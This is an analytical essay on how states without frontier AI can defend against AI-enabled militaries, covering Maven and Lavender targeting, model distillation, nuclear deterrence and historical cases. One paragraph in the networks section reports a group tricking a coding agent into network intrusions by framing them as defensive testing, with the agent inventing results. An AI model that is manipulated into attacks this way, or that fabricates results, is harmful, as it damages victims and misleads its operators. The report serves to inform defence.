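# Security options for states without frontier AI facing AI-enabled militaries

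## AI-enabled militaries and the states that lack frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few firms in the United States and China make all of them, so every other country is a state without frontier AI. Some of these countries are rich and well armed, but most are neither. Any of them may one day face armed forces that use AI to find targets, break into computer networks and watch people, and their governments have to prepare with the money and technology they have.

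The United States and Israel began a war against Iran on 28 February 2026. *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War* (Gupta, 2026) calls it the first conflict in which the US military used frontier AI on such a scale. *The Unintended Consequences of Iran's Asymmetric Strategy and America's AI War* (Feldstein, 2026) notes that Israel, Russia and Ukraine had all built AI into their military operations before then.

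Most of this use is AI-enabled targeting, in which AI finds, identifies and ranks targets, or matches weapons to them, and a person may or may not approve each strike. An autonomous weapon goes further by selecting and attacking targets without further human intervention once someone activates it. The American Maven and Israeli Lavender systems are both examples of AI-enabled targeting, and in both a human makes the final decision, at least formally.

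### One target, before and after Maven

The kill chain is the military term for the steps from detecting a target to striking it and assessing the result. Suppose the target is a missile launcher that a drone has filmed under some trees.

Under the older American process, someone first had to watch the footage. During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, the United States had more cameras running than analysts to watch them, and some footage went unwatched, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. If an analyst spotted a mobile launcher, an officer logged it in an Excel spreadsheet, put it on a PowerPoint slide and sent a Word document up to the commander. Other staff checked the location against radar and intercepted signals, which were on separate terminals, and sometimes carried printouts between them. Then somebody had to find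 an aircraft or battery within range, choose a munition and ask permission to fire, by which time the launcher could be gone. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, estimated that staff spent 97 per cent of their time gathering the data and 3 per cent analysing it.

Project Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon effort to sort drone footage automatically. It led to the Maven Smart System, whose main contractor is the data company Palantir. The system puts drone and satellite imagery, radar, intercepted communications and other feeds on a single map. The version at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024. When a computer-vision model (software that recognises objects in images) detects a launcher, it draws a yellow box around it, and an analyst confirms or rejects the label. The user then selects the launcher,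 and the software lists the aircraft and missile units that could hit it and compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel. It also proposes a direction of attack and a munition, according to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026). The user picks an option, orders the strike and watches the result on the same screen. The software can then process the damage reports and produce a new target list within minutes.

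The human confirms what the object is, chooses a target and a weapon, and gives the order. US officials maintain that an officer reviews every target, but people are doing fewer of the steps around that approval. Rozouvan's *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting* reports, based on conversations with the company in May 2026, that once an operator approves a target, the software can complete the connection from sensor to weapon. In trials, a soldier gave the approval from a phone or tablet.

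Critics worry that this approval may be worth little when the officer is short of time and the recommendation looks certain. Psychologists call this danger automation bias, the tendency to accept what a machine proposes. A US missile strike on a girls' school in Minab on the first day of the war, which killed more than 170 people by Klare's account, shows how hard it is to separate the causes of a mistaken strike. In a preliminary assessment, Central Command found that its maps did not show that a former military site had become a school, and that the site had entered an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. Yet officials told the *New York Times* that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. Both accounts can be true, because software can quickly pass along an old mistake if nobody checks for it.

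### How much faster, and thanks to what

In the first 24 hours of the Iran war, the United States struck more than 1,000 targets, about 42 an hour, with help from the Maven Smart System. CSIS puts this rate at ten times what was possible before Maven existed. The strike count comes from the attacker, US Central Command, according to the research site Vision of Humanity. Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, quotes the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, as giving a total of 13,000 targets over 38 days. That averages about 340 a day, roughly a third of the first day's rate.

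An unnamed US official gave the journalist Katrina Manson a higher figure, saying that language models had increased targeting speed a further fivefold, which would mean about 5,000 targets a day. The totals from Iran fall far short of that rate, but they don't disprove the claim, because by Feldstein's account American planners had largely run out of high-value targets by the ceasefire.

*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024), a study of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, reports that a targeting cell of roughly 20 people using Maven matched the performance of the cell that handled urgent targets in the 2003 Iraq war, which had more than 2,000 staff and a reputation as the most efficient in American history. The comparison needs care because the smaller cell did this in exercises, which began with simulations and ended with live fire at practice targets, and practice targets don't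 jam radios or hide. Probasco also writes that the army hoped to make 1,000 good decisions an hour, counting decisions to leave a target alone. Feldstein gives this as one decision every 72 seconds, which can only be right per person, since 1,000 an hour is one every 3.6 seconds for a cell of 20.

The frontier AI in Maven was for a long time Claude, a language model made by the American firm Anthropic. It let users ask questions about the data in ordinary language and helped them find patterns across thousands of detections. Klare dates Claude's addition to Maven to late 2024 and CSIS to November 2024, when Anthropic and Palantir announced the partnership that brought Claude to Palantir's platform for defence and intelligence agencies. Feldstein, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, wrongly gives 2023, when Palantir published a demonstration of features it planned to build.

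Probasco finished her interviews in February 2024, so the cell of 20 had matched the cell of 2,000 before Claude arrived, using computer vision and a shared map. Much of the gain came from AI well short of the frontier and a great deal of work connecting databases. A weaker state may therefore face this kind of targeting from a neighbour that has no frontier developer either.

The system grew from about 50,000 American users in January 2026 to more than 100,000 by September, and NATO has adopted it too. The system no longer uses Claude. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the firm refused to drop its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) described a fast-tracked migration. A month later, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s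 AI* (Stan, 2026) quoted Palantir's technology chief as saying that the switch was complete and had not affected operations. Washington could change suppliers within the year because OpenAI, Google and SpaceX were available to replace Anthropic, and no other government outside China has a comparable group of domestic suppliers.

### Lavender

Lavender, which the Israeli military reportedly used in Gaza after October 2023, sorts people, whereas Maven mostly looks for objects. *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine and Local Call, relied on six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war.

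The Lavender software reportedly processed data on the population of Gaza to identify members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* (Wolf, 2025) describes the reported steps. Lavender gave most residents a score from 1 to 100, and anyone above a threshold became a proposed target. A human operator checked only that the person was male before putting the name on a list. A second program, "Where's Daddy?", alerted the military when the man reached his family home, and an attack followed.

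The officers said that Lavender marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in the first weeks of the war. One of them spent about 20 seconds on each before authorising a bombing. At that pace, a single officer could approve the whole list in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. The officers also said the army knew that the system erred in about 10 per cent of cases, or up to 3,700 people, sometimes marking those with a loose connection to a militant group or none. Feldstein infers that thousands of civilians were presumably hurt or killed by mistake, but the evidence does not establish this. Nobody has published how many of the 37,000 the army struck, and strikes on family homes would also have killed people who were never on the list.

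The Israeli military rejects this account. In its reply to the *Guardian*, the IDF called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence, denied using AI to identify militants or predict who is one, and said its rules require analysts to examine each target independently. Fortune (2024) could not verify the unnamed officers' claims, and Wolf treats the facts as contested. Later writers often repeat the 20-second approval time and the 10 per cent error rate as settled, but both figures come from this one investigation. The general picture has some support from a *Washington Post* report carried by the NZ Herald, which drew on internal documents and interviews with more than a dozen people. It included the argument that automation had made it easier to generate large numbers of targets, including low-level militants. It seems reasonable to treat the scoring and the volume of targets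 as probable, and the exact approval time and error rate as allegations by insiders.

### Networks and surveillance

AI also helps armed forces and intelligence services break into computers. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group, which it attributed to the Chinese state, had tricked Claude's coding agent into attacking networks by presenting the work as defensive testing. According to *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), the agent did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work against roughly thirty organisations. It scouted networks, exploited weaknesses, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data, while humans made a few of the decisions. It broke into only a small number of the targets, and it invented results, so the operators had to check its work by hand. The tools were mostly ordinary and open source, but the agent replaced much of the skilled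 labour that had been the main limit on how many attacks a group could run at once. That limit had given some protection to states with weak networks, because they were low-priority targets.

AI changes mass surveillance for a similar reason. States have long been able to record far more than people could review. In 2022 the technology chief of the satellite firm Maxar told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to go through a single day of the company's images. AI now does the first review of images, calls, messages and movements, and its output can feed straight into targeting. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools used by the Israeli military in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations, so more surveillance does not always produce better information. States can also collect data from territory they do not control. Gupta notes that the American CLOUD Act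 lets US authorities compel American companies to hand over data from servers anywhere in the world. That includes records another country's ministry keeps on an American cloud, even if the servers are in that country's capital.

### Who lacks frontier AI, and why

The United States and China control about 90 per cent of the computing power used to develop and run frontier AI, and the 50 top-ranked foundation models (large general-purpose models) all come from the two countries. Woodward and Rogoyski take both figures from the Sovereign AI Index of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank.

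Cost is a large part of why states lack frontier AI. The cost of hardware and energy for a frontier model's final training run has grown about 3.5 times a year since 2020, and on that trend a single run for the largest models will cost more than a billion dollars by 2027. The final run is only part of the cost. A cluster of 100,000 AI chips, the standard size for frontier work in 2026, requires three to five billion dollars of capital and 130 to 180 megawatts of electricity. States also need researchers, who are scarce and can choose where to live.

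However, better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of performance by half roughly every eight months, or by a factor of about 2.8 a year. A model that cost tens of millions of dollars to train in 2023 could cost single-digit millions to reproduce in 2026. A determined government can therefore have something like a frontier model from a few years ago quite cheaply, but it can't keep up with the current frontier.

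Training is also only one layer of the AI stack, which consists of the chips, data centres, cloud services, models, data and software that an AI system depends on. A country may own one layer and rent the rest. South Korea has committed $75 billion to its own AI, but its national model project runs on chips from the American firm Nvidia. By Gupta's figures, 90 per cent of AI computing in India runs on American servers.

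These two states, like Canada, are middle powers, with substantial industry and institutions but no frontier AI developer. They can make many of their own weapons and staff a serious AI programme. Most analysis of states without frontier AI concerns middle powers.

Some states, such as the United Arab Emirates and Qatar, are rich but have few people and little territory. The UAE has reportedly invested about $148 billion in AI at home and abroad since early 2024 and has developed its own family of models, Falcon. It still relies on American chips, and access to them came with US export conditions and limits on cooperation with China.

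Lower-income states lack the money and people to train frontier models, and often the electricity. Woodward and Rogoyski consider frontier training out of reach for countries that start with little or no capability, and think attempting it would drain funds from measures that do more for security. Kenya, which hopes to use its geothermal power to host data centres with foreign partners, is one of the better placed. But a programme that South Korea can pay for out of an ordinary budget may still be impossible for Kenya, so much of the advice to "middle powers" does not work for the larger number of poorer countries.

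### Deterrence and the options

Much of a weaker state's planning is about deterrence, because it would rather not fight an AI-enabled military. *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* (Lonergan, 2025) summarises the economist Thomas Schelling's classic account, in which deterrence combines threats and assurances to keep an adversary from doing something it has not yet done. The adversary has to understand the threat, believe it and care about what it stands to lose. It also has to believe that holding back will spare it, because a state that expects punishment either way has no reason to hold back.

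Deterrence by denial makes an attack unlikely to succeed, as when a coastal state mines the only beaches where an invader could land. Deterrence by punishment threatens damage that would outweigh the gain, as when the same state keeps missiles that can reach the invader's oil refineries, whether or not they would stop the landing. Fast targeting is a problem for both, because mines and missiles deter only if enough of them would survive the opening strikes. An attacker that thinks it can find and hit a thousand targets in a day may doubt that they would.

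How worried a government should be depends on how much a lead in AI affects who wins a war, and on how weaker states coped with earlier gaps in military technology. It can make its forces harder to find and hit, defend itself with large numbers of cheap weapons, or threaten harm that the attacker would rather avoid. It can also secure its networks against AI-assisted intrusion. It can obtain AI from abroad and prepare for the supplier to cut it off, rely on allies and arms suppliers, and press for rules on military AI at the United Nations. Few small or lower-income states can afford to do all of this at once.

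## How far a lead in AI decides a war

None of these options would be worth paying for if a state without frontier AI were certain to lose anyway. The argument that it must lose has five premises:

1. The best AI models give the best military systems.
2. The leading country's armed forces can absorb those models, which means buying them, training people to use them and reorganising around them.
3. The resulting systems bring success in battle.
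4. Success in battle achieves the political aim of the war.
5. The lead lasts long enough for the leading country to use it.

The argument needs all five premises, and a premise that holds in one war may not hold in another. The broadest recent case against the argument is *Losing the War of the Future* (Scharre, 2026), a June essay in Foreign Affairs by an analyst at the Center for a New American Security. It argues that cheap drones and AI are making the United States and its adversaries more evenly matched, and that Washington has no discernible advantage in either technology and will not gain one. Scharre writes for Americans who worry about losing their dominance, so the rivals he has in mind are mostly countries like Iran and China. A country with no missile industry and few engineers has less to gain than they do from the change he describes.

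### What the best model adds

The Pentagon's most advanced systems depend on models from firms such as Google and OpenAI. In *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*, Elbaum (2026) concludes that military predominance now comes from having the best models. He adds that a frontier model is necessary but not sufficient, since the armed forces still have to integrate and test it.

Many of the weapons in use do not need a frontier model. Some Ukrainian drones can fly the last several hundred metres to a target by themselves when jamming cuts the link to the pilot. Others travel up to 600 miles without GPS by matching camera images to stored satellite pictures. Maven's early gains in targeting did not need a frontier model either.

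Frontier models usually run in distant data centres, which limits their use at the front, where an enemy will try to cut the connection. According to The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, OpenAI's Pentagon contract gives access only through the cloud, so the military can't build those models into weapons or sensors.

Model quality matters more for headquarters work, such as analysing intelligence and planning strikes, and for breaking into networks. OpenAI and Anthropic both delayed releasing models because they feared how attackers would use them. A state that mainly fears network intrusion therefore has more reason to worry about an opponent's access to frontier models than one that expects a border war with drones and artillery.

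### Getting AI into service

*Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) finds that American military AI still consists mostly of narrow tools that help people process data for intelligence, targeting and logistics. These tools sped up the strikes on Iran but have not changed how the United States fights. The paper draws on interviews and Steckler's own experience as an Army aviation officer.

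Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, thinks AI's military effect depends mainly on how well armed forces assimilate it. In an interview for *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI paper, he compared the armed forces to a guest at a feast whose jaw is wired shut. The problem is easiest to see with drones. In 2023 the Pentagon's Replicator programme set out to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems quickly, but it produced hundreds. Scharre puts Ukraine's output at four million drones a year and the US Army's purchases at 50,000, although the American economy is about 140 times as large.

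Scharre concludes that adopting AI first matters more than inventing it, which fits Michael Horowitz's theory about earlier military technologies. Britain, for example, pioneered aircraft carriers but fell behind Japan and the United States after it put the air force in charge of naval aviation.

These barriers give a weaker state only limited protection. Steckler expects a total war against a rival such as China to lower most of them, but not to solve the shortage of factories and non-Chinese parts. A war against a small country would be less urgent, but also less demanding. An attacker that has absorbed only a little of the available AI may still be far ahead of its victim, which has to absorb AI too, with fewer technicians and less data. Ruzic (2026), in *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, argues that scarcity can help by pushing armed forces towards more lethal choices than well-funded Western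 procurement allows. But some of his evidence, such as Russian strikes with Lancet drones, comes from a large state.

### From battles to war aims

Scharre's claim that methods matter more than equipment relies partly on the work of political scientist Stephen Biddle, who studied land wars between 1956 and 1992. Biddle found that the two sides' military technology was on average less than three years apart. If most wars are between near-equals, technology will rarely look decisive, even if a large lead would be decisive. The 2003 invasion of Iraq, which Scharre also describes, suggests that a large lead can decide battles quickly, since American forces took Baghdad in three weeks.

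Smaller leads can matter as well. The political scientist James Fearon says early use of drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh and helped Ukraine hold back Russian advances. Neither country had frontier AI. In his chapter in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), which covers everything from current models to systems far beyond human ability, Fearon guesses that AI will favour defenders on the ground once more than one state has it, because it improves surveillance and firepower, and attackers have to expose themselves to cross territory. He is less sure about a one-sided lead. If only one side could clear its networks of intruders and disable the enemy's communications, its operations might become much stronger, at least for a while.

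An attacker may win battles without achieving what it went to war for. Despite the thousands of American strikes, the Iranian government was still in place in late June and still tightly controlled the Strait of Hormuz. American leaders should think harder, before the next war, about how force would produce the political outcome they want, according to an analysis from the Council on Foreign Relations. Better models might help with that planning, but in *Strategy and AI, Part I* (Military Strategy Magazine, 2026), M.L.R. Smith expects machine analysis to become so widely available that judgement about ends and means will matter more.

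How far this protects a weaker state depends on what the attacker wants. An attacker that wants to change a government's policy needs somebody in the target country to give in, but it can occupy a border district or destroy a reactor without anyone's consent. Azerbaijan wanted territory and gained it through military success. A small state with a disputed border therefore can't assume that an attacker that wins the battles will still fail to get what it wants.

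### How long a lead lasts

A lead in AI models tends to be short because of distillation, in which a developer trains its own model to imitate a stronger one. The developer sends the stronger model many questions, collects its answers and any reasoning it displays, and trains a cheaper model to give similar answers. The developer needs only the stronger model's output, so controls on chip exports don't prevent this. Scharre reports that Chinese firms including DeepSeek and Moonshot have used distillation to make up for their limited access to advanced chips.

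Elbaum illustrates the savings with a 2023 Stanford project that cost $600, compared with $82,000 to train Llama, a model from the American firm Meta. The Stanford team took the trained Llama and taught it with answers from an OpenAI model, although Elbaum describes Llama as the teacher. The $600 paid only for this last step, which a poor state could also afford if someone else publishes a good model to start from.

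Several Chinese firms publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Scharre cites an estimate from the research group Epoch AI that the best open-weight models were three months behind the frontier in October 2025. The Cipher Brief reports that Epoch puts Chinese open models closer to seven months behind. Elbaum reports that the gap between the top American and Chinese models on Arena, a leaderboard where people vote for the better of two answers, fell from 17 per cent in 2023 to 2.7 per cent in 2026.

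These figures probably understate the lead that matters in war. Votes on chat answers are a poor guide to skill at planning strikes or breaking into networks. The leading firms also have stronger unreleased models, which outsiders can't distil because they can't use them. Scharre thinks restricting access could stretch a three-month lead to 18 months.

Even 18 months is short for armed forces, which The Cipher Brief says take years to turn AI into an advantage on the battlefield. This is a good reason to doubt that the United States can keep a lasting lead over China through better models alone. Other states can still be at a disadvantage, because distillation spreads the model but not the satellites that feed it data, the missiles that hit the targets or the computing power to run thousands of copies at once. Scharre compares computing power to manufacturing capacity in the industrial age,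 and for that reason he wants Washington to keep advanced chips from China. A small state may end up with nearly the same model as its attacker but far less equipment and computing power to use with it, and its hostile neighbours can download the model too.

### What more powerful AI could change

Armed forces fought all of these wars with weaker AI than exists in late 2026. The fighting in Iran stopped on 8 April 2026, and Azerbaijan won its main victory in 2020, two years before ChatGPT was released. The lessons about bureaucracy and war aims probably carry over, because a better model alone does not reform a procurement office or make a government surrender. Lessons about what AI can find, plan or design carry over much less well, so the Iran war gives only a rough minimum for what AI can do in a war.

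Some analysts think more powerful AI could bring a decisive strategic advantage. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) uses this term for a state's ability to get the outcomes it wants by every means of power, and to keep that ability indefinitely. A lead in AI would produce such an advantage only under demanding conditions. The leading country would need AI that outperforms people at most intellectual work. That AI would have to speed up AI research enough that a lead of a few months grew instead of shrinking. It would also have to speed up weapons research, and factories would have to turn the designs into working equipment. Rivals would also have to fail to copy or counter the results in time.

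The falling cost of research is the strongest reason to take seriously the idea that a lead in AI could decide a war. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) consider problems whose answers are easy to check, such as finding an algorithm that breaks a code. They estimate that a team of human experts might spend a million dollars developing one long-shot idea. AI agents could generate and test a thousand for a few hundred dollars, so the search would be worthwhile even if each idea had only a tiny chance of success. They conclude that a lead of several months might bring a massive strategic advantage. As of November 2025, however, they knew of no AI breakthrough that could undermine American military superiority.

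Pruet and colleagues apply similar reasoning to submarines. If AI made undersea sensing advance ten times as fast from 2030, the field would make a century of progress by 2040, when the US Navy will still be introducing submarines meant to stay hidden for decades. They think a small lead could be decisive if AI's abilities jump abruptly, while gradual gains would give other countries time to respond. Jason Pruet worked on both papers and OpenAI sells frontier models, so the two warnings are not independent.

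Fearon doubts that good ideas would become military power so quickly. Someone has to build the factories and train the troops, and each step involves thousands of small decisions by people who disagree. Rivals would also try to catch up. A government could prevent them from distilling its best model by keeping it secret, but Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) note in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that some analysts expect espionage to make any advantage short-lived.

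### Whether AI could defeat a nuclear deterrent

A decisive advantage over a nuclear-armed state would require a way to escape retaliation. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, lists what an attacker would have to do at the same time:

- stop the target from launching before the first warheads land;
- find and destroy its submarines;
- find and destroy its mobile launchers;
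- destroy all its silos;
- intercept any missiles that survive;
- overcome the moral taboo against using nuclear weapons.

Pimpale argues that cost, rather than physics, has kept states from tracking submarines with fleets of radar satellites and underwater drones, and from putting tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. On this forecast, AI could make military hardware ten times cheaper to develop and build by the mid-2030s, and the leading state could then afford both.

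The numbers only partly support this forecast. In Pimpale's example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, a cost-exchange ratio of ten. Pimpale then supposes an interceptor that costs $100,000, a hundredfold cut. A tenfold cut would only bring the interceptor's cost down to the missile's, and even that looks ambitious. Research and overheads make up about half of spending at one of the two rocket companies whose accounts Pimpale cites and two-thirds at the other, so eliminating these expenses would cut total spending only twofold or threefold. The rest of the reduction would have to come from cheaper parts and production, which Pimpale also expects.

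Fearon's main objection is that the attacker could never test the operation, and thousands of uncertain steps would have to go right the first time. This would be true even if the hardware were free. The target could meanwhile add decoys, or even smuggle small nuclear devices into the attacker's country in advance. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, the researchers Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani also argue that deterrence is durable, because even if a first strike destroyed 95 per cent of the Russian or Chinese arsenal, the rest could still do unacceptable damage. A state with 40 warheads would have only two left after such a strike, so this argument is less reassuring for states with small arsenals.

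A disarming strike therefore looks unlikely, but Rendall and colleagues warn that even an unjustified fear of one might make governments quicker to use force in a crisis. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could reduce this danger with credible promises of restraint.

### States with no nuclear weapons

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have no frontier AI developer. All other states without frontier AI lack a nuclear deterrent of their own. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes a "strategic monopoly", which would overturn the nuclear balance, from "subnuclear dominance", which would let a state subdue its adversaries while leaving nuclear deterrence intact. Subnuclear dominance would be enough to defeat almost any country without nuclear weapons or a nuclear-armed ally. Fearon's reassurance doesn't cover these countries. He expects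 AI to help some states seize territory from non-nuclear opponents, though he calls this nothing particularly new in military history.

Whether states without frontier AI could catch up depends partly on how much computing the most useful AI requires. If AI that accelerates science needs far more than anyone has yet invested, Pruet and colleagues think only the United States and perhaps China could build it, and other countries would risk "military irrelevancy" without some kind of international agreement. If it needs little, many states could build it, but small groups might also be able to develop destabilising weapons. The rising cost of frontier training makes it more likely that only a few states can build such AI in the near term. The falling cost of reproducing older models could eventually let more states build it, but the leading states could already be using theirs in the meantime.

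## How weaker states met earlier gaps in military technology

Weaker states have fallen behind in military technology many times, and the political scientist Michael Horowitz has tried to explain which of them catch up. His adoption-capacity theory holds that how far and how fast a military innovation spreads depends on its financial cost, above all the price of each unit, and on how much an armed force has to change its own organisation. That change can mean new training, new career paths and a loss of status for the officers who used to matter most. According to Strategic Studies Quarterly's review of his 2010 book, *The Diffusion of Military Power*, Horowitz uses "innovation" to mean a whole system for applying force, so adopting one takes more than buying the equipment.

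Military innovations that require a lot of money don't always require much reorganisation, or vice versa. Nuclear weapons are very expensive but require comparatively little reorganisation. Suicide bombing is cheap, yet the Provisional IRA and the Basque group ETA never adopted it, because it would have disrupted organisations that already had their own way of fighting. Aircraft carriers require both a lot of money and a lot of reorganisation.

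States that can't adopt a military innovation can counter it, form alliances or shift towards neutrality, according to Horowitz's dissertation, *The diffusion of military power*. Far more countries have countered aircraft carriers with submarines and anti-ship missiles than have tried to operate carriers.

*Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (Horowitz, 2018) applied the theory to AI but did not settle how quickly military AI will spread. If armed forces can use much the same algorithms as businesses, AI should spread quickly, because companies everywhere have reasons to copy it. If the most useful military algorithms have no civilian equivalent, or need more computing power than most countries can buy, the first adopters should keep their lead longer. Software that coordinates a whole battle at machine speed might be one such algorithm.

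Eight years later, both descriptions fit part of the AI stack. In the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *The New Weapons of War, With Michael Horowitz*, Horowitz says that being first brings the most advantage when each unit is expensive and only armed forces would build it, as with stealth aircraft. Missiles and military satellites meet those conditions far better than language models, which helps explain why the models have spread faster.

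The difficulty of adopting a technology within a military organisation also varies by use. Horowitz argues that the Pentagon accepted Project Maven fairly easily because sorting drone footage threatened nobody's standing. He blames bureaucratic resistance for the American failure to fund the X-47B, a drone that could take off from and land on a carrier by itself. Even trivial changes can be slow. Steckler recounts that the US Army took twelve years to replace its fitness test.

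A small army with few fighter pilots to object might adopt new technology faster, but it might also copy the wrong things. Theo Farrell's research on the Irish Army after independence, cited by Horowitz, suggests that armed forces often imitate the structure of stronger ones even when this doesn't serve their interests.

The theory is more useful as a checklist of requirements than as a prediction, because organisational flexibility is hard to measure in advance. Horowitz used the age of terrorist groups as a proxy, but Andrea and Mauro Gilli argued that size would be a better one in an exchange published by H-Diplo/ISSF, a forum for international relations scholars.

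### Why complex weapons are hard to copy

In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2018), the Gillis argue that catching up takes so long because military technology has become more complex and therefore harder to copy than it was before the First World War, when Imperial Germany built a battle fleet to rival Britain's. China struggled to imitate American stealth fighters despite having advantages that Germany lacked, including foreign investment and cyberespionage.

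Stolen blueprints leave out the know-how that thousands of engineers and workers carry in their heads. In an interview, *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can't Steal Its Way* (Gady 2019), Mauro Gilli said that an impurity in a turbine blade or a cooling hole of slightly the wrong diameter can cause a catastrophe. He said China had spent more than $20 billion on aircraft engines in a decade, and its most advanced ones still exploded in ground tests. China has since put its own engines in its stealth fighters, but very few other countries could have kept funding engine development for that long.

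A trained AI model is a file, so it is much easier to copy than a jet engine, and every copy works as well as the original. Know-how matters for training the model and for all the work around it, such as collecting and labelling data. Steckler quotes the manager of a US Army AI programme as saying in 2024 that the Army's data was "spread out all over the place" and unlabelled. A smaller army that downloads a model would still need labelled pictures of local conditions, such as its own border under snow, which it cannot download.

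Most weaker states buy their weapons rather than copy them. A state that can buy a finished drone, with training and spare parts, doesn't need to know how to make the engine, but it does need a willing seller and enough money.

### French torpedo boats and the British answer

After Prussia defeated France in 1871, France gave its army priority in spending, and its navy couldn't match Britain's battleships. The self-propelled torpedo looked like a way to offset this, because a small boat that got close enough could threaten a ship that cost many times as much. The early version ran on compressed air and had an advertised range of about 400 metres (Madsen 2021, *French Torpedo Development before 1914*). France bought the rights and began production in 1873.

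A group of French officers known as the Jeune École, or Young School, planned to guard the coast with torpedo boats while fast cruisers attacked British trade. Canuel (2018), in *From a Prestige Fleet to the Jeune Ecole*, describes the reasoning of an earlier officer, Grivel, who wanted to attack Britain's 50,000 merchant ships rather than its navy's 20,000 guns. Grivel expected insurance rates to climb until, after two or three years, nobody would entrust goods to a British ship. Admiral Théophile Aube became navy minister in January 1886 and stopped work on four battleships. He asked for 120 torpedo boats, 50 gunboats and 16 cruisers, among other vessels.

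Aube also tested the boats at sea in the 1886 exercises. They could get within range of a battleship, but the organisers had arranged for the two sides to meet, so nobody learned whether the boats could find an enemy by themselves. The boats could also keep going for only a few days. An 1892 account from the U.S. Naval Institute confirms this limitation, reporting that torpedo flotillas in French and British manoeuvres had depended on larger ships for shelter, fuel and stores.

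The Royal Navy had the same torpedoes and more money. It built destroyers, fast ships with quick-firing guns, to hunt torpedo boats, and hung nets to protect ships in harbour (Vallery-Radot, 2025, *What does the French 'Jeune Ecole' theory teach us*). Admiral Sir John Fisher reorganised the Mediterranean Fleet's gunnery so that it could sink torpedo boats before they came close enough to fire, according to the Center for Maritime Strategy, an American think tank. Britain also kept its battleships, and the Naval Defence Act of 1889 committed it to a fleet at least as strong as those of any two other countries combined.

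The confrontation came in 1898 at Fashoda, a post on the upper Nile that both countries claimed. Attacks on British trade would have taken far too long to affect the standoff, and torpedo boats in the Channel couldn't stop Britain from supplying its troops through Egypt. France withdrew, and eventually dealt with the stronger navy by allying with it. The two countries settled their colonial disputes in 1904, and under a naval agreement of 1912 the Royal Navy guaranteed the French coast against German attack.

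French politics makes it hard to judge cheap weapons from this case. Canuel counts twenty navy ministers between December 1887 and February 1906. The 1890 building plan called for 260 torpedo boats but left out the support ships they needed to operate away from the coast. The boats still changed naval warfare. The strategist Julian Corbett, quoted in the online magazine War on the Rocks, wrote that small craft had acquired "battle power" for the first time. By 1912 the Royal Navy had given up the idea of blockading enemy ports at close range, partly because of torpedoes and mines.

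That last effect is the most useful one for a small state, which usually wants to keep an attacker at a distance and has no distant outpost to defend. The British response is discouraging, because it shows that a stronger opponent can buy the cheap weapon too and spend more on defending against it. When Gady raised China's cheap anti-ship missiles, Mauro Gilli replied that no country has a monopoly on asymmetric moves, and that the American B-1 bomber had forced the Soviet Union to build very expensive air defences.

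In *Naval History as Intellectual History*, Peden cautions against applying the Jeune École's ideas too far from the setting that produced them. One difference is that Britain needed years to design and build destroyers, whereas an armed force today can sometimes defeat a new drone tactic with a software update.

### Chad's victory over Libya

In the mid-1980s Libya held much of northern Chad with Soviet tanks, jets and a chain of bases. Chad was one of the poorest countries in the world and had almost no tanks or combat aircraft. In 1987 its soldiers mounted anti-tank missiles and machine guns on Toyota pickups, drove round Libyan positions at high speed and attacked from several sides at once. By the usual account, they destroyed or captured about 100 tanks at Fada in January while losing three trucks. They took the large air base at Ouadi Doum in March. In September they raided an air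 base inside Libya, and Libya agreed to a ceasefire six days later.

Chad had help that other small states can't count on. France supplied anti-tank missiles, and French aircraft protected southern Chad from Libyan bombers. The United States sent arms and money. When Chad captured the town of Aouzou in August, France refused to extend its air cover that far north, and Libya retook the town within three weeks.

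Libya's own failings mattered at least as much. Its troops did little scouting and had lost the Chadian allies who had done much of their infantry fighting. In Horowitz's terms, Libya had spent the money a modern army requires without making the necessary organisational changes.

The pickup tactics would be far more dangerous for the forces using them if the opponent had good surveillance. A column of trucks raises dust by day and shows up on infrared cameras at night, and finding vehicles in images is one of the things military AI does best. The Libyan weakness may well recur, though, because a poor state's neighbour might buy an AI targeting system from abroad and still lack the trained people and reliable data to use it.

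The Toyota War between Chad and Libya is famous because the weaker side won. Books and staff-college lectures cover successful resistance much more than ordinary defeats. At Omdurman in September 1898, General Kitchener's army killed some 10,000 Sudanese fighters with artillery and machine guns and lost about 50 of its own men. People looking for ways to resist a stronger army seldom study the Sudanese side of that battle. They also tend to overlook governments that gave in to a threat before any fighting started. A collection of famous underdog victories will therefore make resistance look easier than it was.

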